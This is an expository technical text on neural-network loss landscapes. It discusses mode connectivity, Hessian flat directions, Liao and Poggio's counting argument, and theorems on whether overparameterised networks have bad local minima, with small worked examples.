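A smooth descent along a line also does not rule out bad local minima elsewhere. The line leads to a good solution by construction, because one end is a network already trained to low loss. In Sun and colleagues' example, the loss falls steadily from 0.88 to zero along the straight line from (−2, 1.5) to the solution at (−2, 3), yet the same landscape has bad local minima at every point where b = 1 and a is positive. A two-dimensional slice has the same weakness, because it shows only two directions out of hundreds of thousands.

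The smooth fall in loss along the line is less general than it first seemed. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed it for MNIST. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line and fell only near the end. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Frankle tested a grid of 100 points and found no fall before the end point. Frankle then started the line from later points in training. On CIFAR-10, barriers appeared when the line started from about step 16 of 62,560. They disappeared for starting points after about 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 and 8,000 for VGG-16. SGD still reached the end point, so it must have gone round the barriers or over them.

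These losses are on test images, but Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found the same lack of connection between the line and training success using the training loss. They counted how often the loss rose somewhere on the line among networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing pictures). With SGD and batch normalisation, this never happened at step sizes up to 0.1, but it happened in 17% of networks at 0.3, 83% at 1.0 and all of them at 3.0. With Adam, it was common at much smaller step sizes. Every network in the count had reached a training loss below 0.1, so these rises did not prevent any of them from training.

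Lucas and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for the loss to fall all the way along the line. As the weights move along the line, the network's outputs trace a curve. If the loss is squared error, the curve ends exactly at the correct answers, and it turns through less than 90 degrees in total, then the loss falls all the way. This is because every later direction of travel points at least partly the same way as the current one, so the outputs are always moving closer to the target. A steady fall in loss may therefore mean only that the outputs change in a nearly straight way between two particular networks, which is a much narrower fact than the absence of bad minima.

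Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the loss along the straight line from initial to trained weights predicts test accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the data, starting weights, optimiser and architecture, and found that the shape did not reliably predict accuracy. Without weight decay, some runs had barriers and others did not. In the setting with the best accuracy, the loss stayed flat along the line and dropped suddenly near the end.

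One experiment started training from the weights at the top of a barrier, where the loss was higher than at an ordinary random start. Training from there was faster than from the random start, reached higher test accuracy, and left no barrier between the new start and finish. A point that looks like an obstacle on a one-dimensional slice of the loss can therefore be a good starting point for training.

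### Paths between two solutions

The straight line between two separately trained solutions usually crosses a loss barrier. Goodfellow and colleagues found one between networks trained from different random seeds, and Lucas and colleagues found barriers between ten Fashion-MNIST classifiers that all had a loss below 0.01. This could mean that each solution lies in its own isolated basin.

The two-weight loss shows why this does not follow, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out. The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. Their average, (1.25, 1.25), has an output of 1.5625 and a loss of 0.32, but the curve ab = 1 connects the two settings at zero loss. Between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the barrier on the straight line is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves the general version. If scaling up one layer's weights and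 scaling down the next layer's can leave the network's output unchanged, as with ReLU units, the barrier on the straight line between two solutions can be arbitrarily high. Such a barrier reflects how the weights represent the function more than any difficulty in training.

Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues, both in 2018, found curved paths of almost constant low loss between networks trained from different random starts, in work that Vlaar and Frankle summarise. The phenomenon is now known as mode connectivity, a "mode" being a trained solution. One common construction is a quadratic Bézier curve,

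w(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) p + t² w₂,

which starts at one solution, bends towards a control point p and ends at the other solution. The researcher keeps the two ends fixed and trains only p, to lower the loss along the curve. In the two-weight example, the control point (0.75, 0.75) is enough. The highest loss on the curve between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) is then below 0.0003, compared with 0.32 on the straight line.

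Recent work has looked for low-loss paths between solutions in other settings. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* reports a high loss barrier on the straight line and a flat loss along a Bézier curve for two ways of training such networks. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) finds low-loss paths between solutions from two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, but a substantial barrier on the straight line. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) looks for paths in generative models and in contrastive models, which learn by telling matching pairs of inputs from non-matching ones.

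Some of the older evidence is weaker than it looks, however. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that the two ResNet-50 networks that Garipov and colleagues connected on ImageNet had both started from the same pre-trained model, and branches of one run are much easier to connect. The same paper re-ran one published path-finding method four times and got worst-case training losses between 0.5 and 1.5. Random guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gives 2.3, so the loss along these paths was not low. A failed search does not prove that no path exists, but the claim that solutions are always connected rests on fewer clean cases than the number of papers suggests.

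Another cause of barriers is the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, has two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping them flips the sign of all four weights. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input. A layer of only 16 units has about 21 trillion possible orders, so two separate runs will practically never produce the same one.

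*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that Entezari and colleagues first formulated and tested the conjecture that barriers between networks disappear once one allows for reordering their units. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed algorithms that reorder the units of one network to match the other before averaging. *BUMP* reports that they achieved a barrier of zero between networks matched this way.

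Matching units is not always enough to remove the barrier between two networks. Jordan and colleagues showed that even after matching, the units' responses in an averaged network can vary too little from input to input, and proposed rescaling them to correct this. The 2025 paper on symmetry also proves that in one kind of network the barrier can be arbitrarily large however the units of the first two layers are reordered, though reordering units in other layers might lower it.

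If unit matching works, many of Liao and Poggio's separate basins may be the same basin with the units in a different order. They averaged the networks without matching units, so the barriers they found between early branches cannot settle whether the basins are distinct. This matters little for training, which only has to take a network from its starting weights to any one solution, not from one solution to another.

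Connected solutions are not evidence against bad minima either. Every end point in these experiments is a network that trained successfully, so a bad minimum that trapped a run would normally be left out of the comparison. Solutions can also be disconnected in a loss that has no bad local minima. In the two-weight loss, for example, no low-loss path joins the solutions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because any path between them passes through a point where a is zero and the loss is 1.

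A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The loss is then (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)², and the old solutions become (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the first unit, with zeros for the second. The path a₁ = b₁ = s, a₂ = b₂ = √(1 − s²) connects them as s goes from 1 to −1. The output is s² + (1 − s²) = 1 along the whole path, so the loss stays at zero. The second unit's contribution to the output rises from 0 to 1 as the first unit's weights fall to zero, then returns to 0 as those weights continue to −1.

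## Why do zero-error solutions form continuous sets?

The solutions of the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² form a curve with two branches, and adding a second hidden unit is enough to join them. Large networks also have continuous sets of solutions, mainly because they have more weights than equations to satisfy. Liao and Poggio used this fact to argue that training tends to find zero-error minima because these are flat in many directions, while bad local minima are not. Counting weights and equations supports their claim about zero-error minima. However, their claim about bad minima has clear counterexamples, and the step from flatness to successful training relies on noise, which full-batch gradient descent does not have.

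### Counting weights and equations

Suppose a network has K weights, written w, and must produce N numbers in total, where N is the number of training examples times the number of outputs. Let r₁(w), …, r_N(w) be the gaps between the network's outputs and the correct answers. The network has zero training error if and only if every gap is zero, which gives N equations in K unknowns. If the equations were linear and independent, their solutions would form a flat space of dimension K − N. For example, the solutions of one linear equation in three unknowns form a plane.

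The implicit function theorem extends the count to a network's nonlinear equations, whose solutions can form curved surfaces. It uses the Jacobian J, the N × K matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. If the rows of J are linearly independent at an exact fit (J has rank N), then near that point N of the weights are smooth functions of the other K − N, so the exact fits there form a smooth surface of dimension K − N. For the two-weight network, J is the single row (b, a), which is never zero on the curve ab = 1, so the solutions form a surface of dimension one. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, point out that the rank condition is equivalent to the neural tangent kernel JJᵀ having full rank, a common assumption in the theory of training.

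The rows of J are rarely dependent at an exact fit. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that the set of exact fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension K − N, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the answers. The proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that for almost every list of answers, J has rank N at every exact fit. The two-weight network with the answer 0 is an exception. The solutions of ab = 0 are the two axes, which cross at the origin, where J is zero. Changing the answer to 0.001 turns the cross into a smooth curve.

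Sard's theorem requires outputs that vary smoothly with the weights, but the outputs of a ReLU network have kinks. However, they are polynomials in the weights as long as no unit switches on or off for any training example. The count therefore also holds for ReLU networks, with the same kind of exception, at exact fits where no unit's input is zero.

None of this guarantees that an exact fit exists. Cooper proved existence for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, by constructing a solution. Take three examples with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and answers 1, 0 and 1. Give three ReLU units the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so that each example switches on one more unit than the example before it. With outgoing weights m₁, m₂ and m₃, the equations are

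0.5m₁ = 1,
1.5m₁ + 0.5m₂ = 0,
2.5m₁ + 1.5m₂ + 0.5m₃ = 1.

Solving the three equations in order gives m₁ = 2, m₂ = −6 and m₃ = 10. Each unit has an incoming weight, a threshold and an outgoing weight, so the network has nine parameters. The equations are independent in the outgoing weights alone, so J has rank 3 and the exact fits near this one form a six-dimensional surface.

For CIFAR-10, the construction needs a last hidden layer of at least 50,000 units, far wider than in any network described so far. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2020) expects exact fits to exist at widths far below the number of examples, but does not prove this.

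### Curvature at an exact fit

The same count determines the curvature. For the squared loss L = r₁² + … + r_N² (averaging instead of summing only rescales it), differentiating twice gives the Hessian

H = 2JᵀJ + 2 Σ rᵢ ∇²rᵢ.

At an exact fit every rᵢ is zero, so the second term vanishes. The first term has rank at most N, so at least K − N of the K eigenvalues are zero. If J has rank N, the other N are positive. Cooper proved this, making precise a conjecture by Wu, Zhu and E. They had found that most eigenvalues were near zero in small trained networks and guessed that the corresponding directions lie along a surface of solutions.

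On the curve ab = 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 0, in the direction (a, −b) along the curve, and 2(a² + b²). The second eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1), 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although all three networks compute the same function. These differences in curvature matter when gradient descent takes finite steps, because it can't settle where the curvature is too high for its step size.

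The rank bound is guaranteed only at exact fits. At a bad local minimum some of the gaps rᵢ are not zero, so the Hessian's second term remains and the count of K − N flat directions no longer follows. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) states the bound without this restriction, but the origin of the two-weight loss is a counterexample. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so its rank is two although there is only one equation.

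### Flat directions from symmetry

Flat directions also arise when different weights compute the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) applies this rescaling to whole layers to show that a minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function.

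Every continuous symmetry of this kind gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue at any critical point that the symmetry moves. The symmetry maps critical points to critical points, so the gradient stays zero along the whole curve of equivalent weights, and the Hessian is zero in the direction of the curve. The argument holds at any loss, for good and bad critical points alike.

Cross-entropy has a further symmetry. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so adding the same vector to the incoming weights of every output unit leaves the loss unchanged. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this symmetry to show that, for a network with two outputs and h units in its last hidden layer, the Hessian of the loss has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues (h if the last layer has no bias). This holds wherever the Hessian exists, not only at critical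 points.

Symmetry can create continuous sets of solutions even when the equations outnumber the weights. Suppose a small network fits the data exactly and we add a copy of one of its hidden units. If the original unit had outgoing weight v, the two units can have outgoing weights tv and (1 − t)v, and the output is the same for every t. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) starts from a network with the fewest hidden units that can fit the data, whose solution is unique up to the order of those units. It shows that adding one unit to each layer connects all the reordered copies of the solution into a single zero-loss set.

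Splitting a unit also preserves bad critical points, where the gradient is zero but the loss is positive. If the small network has one, the enlarged network has a zero gradient for every value of t, so the point becomes a line of bad critical points. The same 2021 paper counts the sets that arise in this way. These sets far outnumber the pieces of the zero-loss set in networks just beyond the minimal size, but the zero-loss pieces are more numerous in very wide networks.

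Rescaling symmetry also determines which solution noise-free descent reaches. Under gradient flow on the two-weight loss, a² − b² never changes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys such conserved quantities. In the previous section, the perturbed weights (1.2, 1) started with a² − b² = 0.44, so gradient flow took them to the only point on that branch of ab = 1 with the same value.

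### Measured curvature

Measurements of trained networks are consistent with zero-error solutions forming continuous sets. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found that the eigenvalues fall into a large group near zero and a few separate large ones. The large ones depend on the data, and the group near zero becomes more concentrated as the network grows. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found the same division, and adding weights while holding the data fixed only enlarged the group near zero. They argued that classical ideas about basins may mislead in such flat landscapes, which also bears on Liao and Poggio's basin model.

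*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) measured the Hessian eigenvalues of a network with 28 million weights and 50,000 training examples. Even if every example imposed ten equations, the count would predict at least 27.5 million zero eigenvalues (98%) at an exact fit. The measured eigenvalues were strongly concentrated at zero, but some were still negative after hundreds of epochs. A local minimum has no negative eigenvalues, so the trained weights were at best near one.

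It is also hard to tell from a spectrum why an eigenvalue is near zero. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes most of them to symmetries that hold only approximately. In a network without nonlinearities, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged. With 1,000 units in the layer, this gives up to a million flat directions, whereas ReLU units allow only the 1,000 rescalings. According to the paper, ReLU breaks the other symmetries only weakly, so the directions that would have been flat are slightly curved. These small eigenvalues are not evidence that the network has fitted the data.

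### The polynomial argument

Liao and Poggio reached the count K − N by treating the network as a system of polynomial equations. They replaced each ReLU with a polynomial of degree ℓ, which can approximate it arbitrarily closely over a bounded range. In their tests, a network with a polynomial nonlinearity performed similarly to a ReLU network. With polynomial nonlinearities, fitting N examples exactly means solving N polynomial equations in the K weights.

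They took the degree of each equation to be ℓ^d for a network with d layers, but that is the degree in the inputs. The degree in the weights is higher because each layer multiplies in its own weights. For example, two layers of squaring units give degree 6 instead of 4. Using the higher degree only makes their bound larger.

By Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a system of polynomial equations has no complex solution exactly when one can multiply the equations by suitable polynomials and add the results to get 0 = 1. Otherwise the complex solutions form a set of dimension at least K − N. When there are as many weights as equations, Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions to the product of the degrees, ℓ^(dN). For real solutions, Liao and Poggio used a smaller estimate by Shub and Smale, ℓ^(dN/2), and concluded that for CIFAR the number of isolated solutions "may be as high as" 2^(10^5).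 This figure, which has about 30,000 digits, matches N = 50,000, ℓ = 2 and d = 4.

This number is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Bézout's theorem gives only an upper bound and counts complex solutions, while weights are real numbers. The equation x² + y² + 1 = 0 has a whole curve of complex solutions and no real ones. The equation x² + y² = 0 has exactly one real solution, the origin, although one equation in two unknowns usually gives a curve. The Shub–Smale estimate is an average over random polynomials, and a network's equations are far from random, since they are all the same polynomial with different data.

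Replacing the ReLU is also risky, as Liao and Poggio acknowledged, because a function and its close approximation can have very different numbers of zeros. For example, ReLU(w) = 0 for every w below zero, but a polynomial that approximates the ReLU has only finitely many zeros. The implicit function theorem doesn't require the approximation or complex numbers, and it gives the dimension of the solution set near any real exact fit where J has full rank.

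The larger problem is that the count does not apply to their own experiment. An exact fit to ten outputs per image would impose 500,000 equations, more than their network has weights. Chemnitz and colleagues state that when there are fewer weights than equations, there is generically no exact fit. Liao and Poggio described their regression theory as a lower bound on the number of solutions for classification, but here that lower bound would be zero. The count does apply to larger networks on the same images. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, so its exact fits, if any exist, would form a surface of about 10.5 million dimensions. Fitting all 8.1 million augmented images exactly would impose 81 million equations, again more than the network has weights.

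The experiment requires only correct classification, which imposes inequalities rather than exact fits. Every zero-error classifier is therefore surrounded by others, so the weights that classify every training image correctly, if any do, form a region of the full dimension K. This is true with or without overparameterisation, so in classification zero-error solutions almost automatically form continuous sets. The difficult questions are whether any such solutions exist and whether training reaches them.

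### Are bad minima less flat?

Liao and Poggio claim in Proposition 1 that there are very many zero-error minima and that these are highly degenerate, "unlike the local non-zero minima". Their argument is also based on counting equations. A critical point of the squared loss satisfies Σ rᵢ ∇rᵢ = 0, which is K equations, one for each weight. Exact fits satisfy all of them because every rᵢ is zero. Any other critical point has to solve K equations in K unknowns, and such a system usually has isolated solutions.

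But this count assumes that the K equations are independent, and symmetry makes some of them redundant. If each weight of a ReLU unit is multiplied by the slope of the loss in that weight, the products for the incoming weights have the same sum as those for the outgoing weights. In the two-weight example, both sums are 2ab(ab − 1). Each hidden unit therefore makes one equation redundant, whatever the loss, so bad minima can form continuous sets too.

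Sun and colleagues' example from the first section, (1 + a(b − 1)²/8)², is a counterexample to Liao and Poggio's argument. It is the loss of a single unit with the polynomial nonlinearity (z − 1)²/8, which belongs to the class of networks for which they called the argument rigorous. The Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 0.5 at the bad minimum (1, 1), and 0 and 2.5 at the exact fit (−2, 3). Each minimum therefore has one flat direction, and the bad minimum is less sharply curved in the other direction.

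If a very wide network has any bad minima, they are not isolated, because the loss stays constant along some directions from each of them. Cooper's 2020 paper covers networks trained with squared loss in which every hidden layer has more units than there are training examples. Let n be the number of examples, m the number of units in the last hidden layer and q the number of outputs. Each output has m + 1 incoming weights including its bias, but these affect the training loss only through n numbers, the output's values on the examples, so at least m + 1 − n directions leave the loss unchanged. The Hessian at every critical point therefore has at least (m + 1 − n)q zero eigenvalues. With 50,000 examples, 60,000 units and ten outputs, that is at least 100,010.

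A weaker form of the proposition could still be true, since exact fits may have more flat directions than typical bad minima. But flatter critical points do not always have lower loss. Cooper found a family of critical points in networks with at least four layers and a smooth nonlinearity that is zero at zero input. At these points, the network ignores its input and always outputs the average answer. With one output, K − 1 of the K Hessian eigenvalues are zero, compared with K − N at a typical exact fit. Cooper does not show that these points are minima, and leaves open whether gradient flow from a random start can end at them.

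The appendix of Liao and Poggio's paper also contains a corollary stating that "non-zero minima exist with higher dimensionality than the zero-error global minima". It gives the dimensionality as K, the number of weights, for the non-zero minima and N, the number of data points, for the zero-error minima. This seems to contradict Proposition 1, because read literally it would make bad minima flat in more directions than good ones. But K and N are the numbers of equations for critical points and for exact fits. If "dimensionality" means the number of equations, the corollary agrees with the proposition, because more equations leave fewer free directions. *Theory II* (Poggio and Liao, 2018), the journal version, omits the corollary and softens the proposition to say that bad minima are "usually not degenerate".

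### The volume argument

Flatness alone does not explain why training ends at a flat minimum. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, proposed a mechanism based on noise. An SGD step is a full-batch step plus an error with mean zero, and because the error averages over a batch of examples, its distribution is roughly Gaussian. This resembles the Langevin equation from physics, which describes a particle that moves downhill while random kicks of constant strength push it around. In the long run, the probability density of finding the particle at w is proportional to

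exp(−L(w)/T),

where T measures the strength of the kicks.

The probability density is the same at all points of equal loss, so of two equally deep regions, the particle spends more time in the larger one. Zhang and colleagues simulated noisy descent on a loss with two equally deep minima, one twice as wide as the other in every direction. The wide minimum's advantage grows quickly with dimension. It has about twice the volume of the narrow one in one dimension and about 32 times the volume in five, which would give it roughly 97% of the probability. With a million weights the preference would be overwhelming, so SGD should find zero-error minima if they are the flat ones.

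The conclusion depends on that condition, because the formula also favours flat regions with a high loss. At T = 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 contributes a width of about 0.25 to the effective volume, and a flat direction of length 1 contributes four times as much. Replacing a hundred such curved directions with flat ones multiplies the volume by about 10^60, enough to outweigh a difference in loss of almost 1.4. A flat valley with a high loss could therefore attract the weights more than a sharply curved minimum with zero loss. Zhang and colleagues assumed that deeper minima have broader basins, which comes close to assuming the result.

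Rescaling makes the volumes hard to compare. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers belongs to a connected region of nearly constant loss with infinite volume. They repeatedly rescale the layers, starting from a small box around the minimum. The box's volume grows without limit if the layers have different numbers of weights, and if the numbers are equal, the rescaling produces infinitely many separate boxes of the same volume. The theorem covers good and bad minima alike. Confining the weights to a bounded space makes the volumes finite, and Zhang and colleagues reported that doing so hardly changed their simulations, but the comparison then depends on where the bounds are.

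SGD also differs from the Langevin equation in how its noise behaves. At an exact fit, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD's noise vanishes, whereas Langevin noise never stops. At a bad minimum, the individual gradients generally cancel without being zero, so SGD's noise continues. This could help SGD leave bad minima and stay at exact fits, for a reason that doesn't depend on volume.

An SGD run with small steps would also end long before it approached the long-run distribution. Li and colleagues note that, under general conditions, the number of steps needed to jump between basins should grow exponentially with the inverse of the step size. In their analysis, SGD with a small step size follows gradient descent until it is close to a surface of minima. The noise then moves it slowly along the surface, over a number of steps proportional to the inverse square of the step size. So at small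 step sizes, noise mainly affects which minimum on the surface SGD ends at.

There is little direct evidence for a link between volume and training. Zhang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights of a trained network in a random direction before the loss rose by 0.05. The average distance was 45.4 on MNIST and 17.0 on CIFAR-10, but only 6.9 and 5.7 when the training labels were random. These figures compare good minima on real labels with good minima on random labels. They did not measure a bad minimum, which they would have needed to do to test the claim that SGD avoids bad minima because they are small.

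Even if the volume argument were right about SGD, it would not explain Liao and Poggio's full-batch result. Full-batch gradient descent has no noise, so T is zero and the starting point determines the path of the weights. Poggio and Liao conclude in their journal article that SGD is biased towards degenerate minima compared with full-batch gradient descent, which does not explain the full-batch result either.

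Without noise, the chance of reaching a given minimum depends on the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which descent reaches it. This can be quite different from the size of the low-loss region at the bottom. In Sun and colleagues' example, among points with |a| below some limit, the region with loss within a small ε of zero has only about 1.4 times the area of the bad region, where a is positive and the loss is within ε of 1. If noise made descent favour volume alone, descent would spend about 1.4 times as long in the good region as in the bad one. Under gradient flow, by contrast, 30% of starts spread evenly in all directions around the point (0, 1) end at a bad minimum, because the wedge of bad starts spans about 109 of the 360 degrees.

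## Do overparameterised networks have bad local minima?

For the squared loss, a short calculation shows where any bad local minimum has to be. Let r be the list of the N gaps between the network's outputs and the correct answers, and J the Jacobian. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = 2Jᵀr.

If J has full row rank N, then Jᵀr is zero only when r is zero, so a critical point with a full-rank Jacobian is an exact fit. Bad local minima can therefore occur only where J has rank below N. The two-weight network has J = (b, a), which is zero only at the origin, the saddle point. In Sun and colleagues' example, with loss (1 + a(b − 1)²/8)², J is ((b − 1)²/8, a(b − 1)/4), which is zero along the line b = 1. That line contains all the bad minima.

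With cross-entropy, the gradient has the same form, with r replaced by the gaps between predicted probabilities and labels. These gaps are never all zero at finite weights, so no point with a full-rank Jacobian is a critical point.

The calculation helps only if J can have full row rank. J has one column per weight, and Liao and Poggio's network has fewer weights than outputs on the training set, so its Jacobian is rank-deficient everywhere. In larger networks, J can have full row rank for most weight settings and still lose it for some. The theorems for and against bad minima differ mainly in what they establish about those exceptional settings.

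### Networks without nonlinearities

The two-weight network is the smallest example of a linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of the squared loss is global in a linear network with two layers. Kawaguchi extended this to any depth in 2016 and showed that all other critical points are saddle points.

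Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) give a more general version in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. It holds for any differentiable loss whose only critical points, as a function of the network's end-to-end matrix, are global minima, provided every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input numbers and ten outputs, ten units per hidden layer are enough.

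The theorem also gives a test for whether a critical point is a global minimum or a saddle. The test treats the product R of the weight matrices as a single free variable. If the slope of the loss in R is zero, the critical point is a global minimum, and otherwise it is a saddle. For the two-weight loss, R = ab and the loss is (R − 1)², which has slope −2 at R = 0, so the origin is a saddle.

However, a linear network of any depth computes only linear functions, so extra weights cannot reduce its loss below that of ordinary linear regression. The theorem shows that multiplying layers together does not by itself create bad minima, but it does not show any effect of overparameterisation. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) extends a conditional form of the theorem to tree tensor networks, which can compute some nonlinear functions.

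### One very wide layer

Nguyen and Hein (2018), in *Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs*, apply the Jacobian argument layer by layer to convolutional networks with squared loss. One hidden layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, and the next layer must be fully connected. From that layer to the output, layer widths must not increase, and the nonlinearities must be differentiable and strictly monotonic.

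Let F be the matrix of the wide layer's responses, with one row per example and one column per unit. The gradient in the weights that lead out of the wide layer then has length at least

s(F) · ∏ dₗ s(Wₗ) · ‖r‖,

where s means the smallest singular value, which is positive when a matrix has full rank. The product runs over the later weight matrices Wₗ, and dₗ is the smallest slope of the nonlinearity just before each one. If every factor in front of ‖r‖ is positive, a zero gradient forces r to be zero. Nguyen and Hein prove that the weights at which some factor vanishes have zero volume, provided that the nonlinearities up to the wide layer are analytic. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, is an example. They conclude that a sufficiently wide network has "almost no bad local minima".

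The "almost" matters because the exceptional points could include bad local minima even though they have zero volume. The exact fits also have zero volume, and they include every good minimum. Nguyen and Hein conjecture that no exceptional point is a bad local minimum, partly because each has neighbours from which a descending path leads to zero loss. They take this to contradict the point being a local minimum. But in Sun and colleagues' example, (1, 1) is a bad local minimum even though a path that never goes uphill leads from (1, 1.1) through it to zero loss.

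The width condition is more realistic than it sounds, because a convolutional layer has many units even when it has few weights. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. By Nguyen and Hein's count, the widest layer has at least 3 million units in VGG, 1.3 million in Inception v3 and v4, about 800,000 in ResNet and GoogLeNet, and 700,000 in Xception.

VGG meets this condition, but the theorem still does not cover it. VGG uses ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest response in each patch), and its widest layer, the first, is followed by another convolutional layer. Nguyen and Hein leave open the case where the next layer is convolutional. If that layer were fully connected, it would need at least 1,000 units, because the theorem requires that widths not increase from there to the output layer, which has 1,000 units for ImageNet. The weight matrix between the first two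 layers would then have at least 3 billion entries.

Their experiment also suggests that the theorem does not explain why training works. They trained a sigmoid network on MNIST with Adam, varying the number of filters in the first layer. The layer needs 89 filters to have more units than the 60,000 training images, but the network classified every training image correctly with 30 filters and got only eight wrong with ten. At 89 filters the smallest singular value of F was 2 × 10⁻⁸, so the lower bound on the gradient was nearly zero even though the matrix had full rank.

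### Bad minima in which a ReLU network is linear

ReLU networks fall outside Nguyen and Hein's theorem, and bad local minima are easy to construct in them. A network of three ReLU units with no output bias has one on the three examples from the previous section, which have inputs 1, 2 and 3 and answers 1, 0 and 1. It occurs when every unit has incoming weight 0, bias 1 and outgoing weight 2/9. Each unit then outputs 1 for every input, so the network always outputs 2/3, and the sum of its squared errors is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 2/3.

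After any small change to the weights, every unit is still active on all three inputs, so the output remains a straight line. No straight line fits these targets better than the constant 2/3. This point is therefore a local minimum with loss 2/3, although the same network can fit the data exactly. The Jacobian has rank 2 instead of 3 because small changes to the weights can alter only the slope and intercept of the line.

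Yun and colleagues prove that bad local minima exist for almost any regression dataset. Their theorem covers networks with a single output and one hidden layer of at least two ReLU-like units. It requires that the inputs are distinct and that no linear function fits the targets exactly. At the minima they construct, the biases are large enough to switch on every unit for every example, and the remaining weights reproduce the least-squares linear fit. The unit's slopes on either side of zero need to differ only slightly, for example 1 and 1 + ε. Widening the network doesn't remove these minima, because the network still computes a linear function of the examples when every unit is switched on.

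Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extend the result to any depth, all reasonable differentiable losses and every continuous nonlinearity that has a straight segment but is not a polynomial. Each hidden layer again needs at least two units, and the target must not be a linear function plus a constant. They cover continuous target functions as well as finite training sets. They note that, for finite datasets with squared loss, the spurious minima can have a loss arbitrarily far above the best one, and that a penalty on large weights does not in general remove them.

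They also give lower bounds on the dimension of the sets of bad minima. In a network with K weights and d-dimensional inputs, the minima at which the network is linear form a set of dimension at least K − d − 1. Nonlinearities with a constant segment, such as the ReLU, give an even larger set, of dimension at least K − 1. This set includes networks in which a whole hidden layer is switched off for every example, so that the output is a constant and the only remaining condition is that this constant is the best one.

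Bad minima can be more degenerate than exact fits, which contradicts Liao and Poggio's claim that they are less so. In the three-unit network above, the exact fits form six-dimensional surfaces, while the bad minima form a surface of dimension 9 − 1 − 1 = 7. For a ReLU network with one output and 50,000 examples, the exact fits typically have dimension K − 50,000, while the largest set of bad minima has dimension at least K − 1.

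The harder part of proving such a theorem is showing that the linear solution is never the best one the network can reach. Earlier proofs constructed a better network by hand for each kind of unit. Christof and Kowalczyk instead use the universal approximation theorem, which states that weighted sums of enough units can approximate any continuous function.

With one hidden layer and squared loss, if one unit carries the best linear fit, adding a second can lower the loss unless the data are linear. Let r be the errors left by the linear fit. Adding a unit with a small outgoing weight v changes the loss by about −2v times the inner product of r with the unit's responses. Since v can have either sign, no unit could lower the loss only if r were perpendicular to the responses of every possible unit, and so to all weighted sums of them. But those sums can approximate r itself, so r would be zero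 and the data would be linear.

### Paths that never go uphill

The bad minimum in the three-unit example is not in a bad valley, because a path leads from it to zero loss without the loss ever rising. First, all the outgoing weight shifts onto the first unit, so that the outgoing weights change from (2/9, 2/9, 2/9) to (2/3, 0, 0) while the output stays at 2/3. The other two units now contribute nothing, so their incoming weights and biases can change without affecting the loss. They change until the second unit responds with x and the third with ReLU(x − 2). Finally, the outgoing weights move in a straight line to (2, −1, 2), where the network computes 2 − x + 2 ReLU(x − 2) and fits all three examples exactly. During this last stage all the errors shrink by the same factor, so the loss falls steadily from 2/3 to zero.

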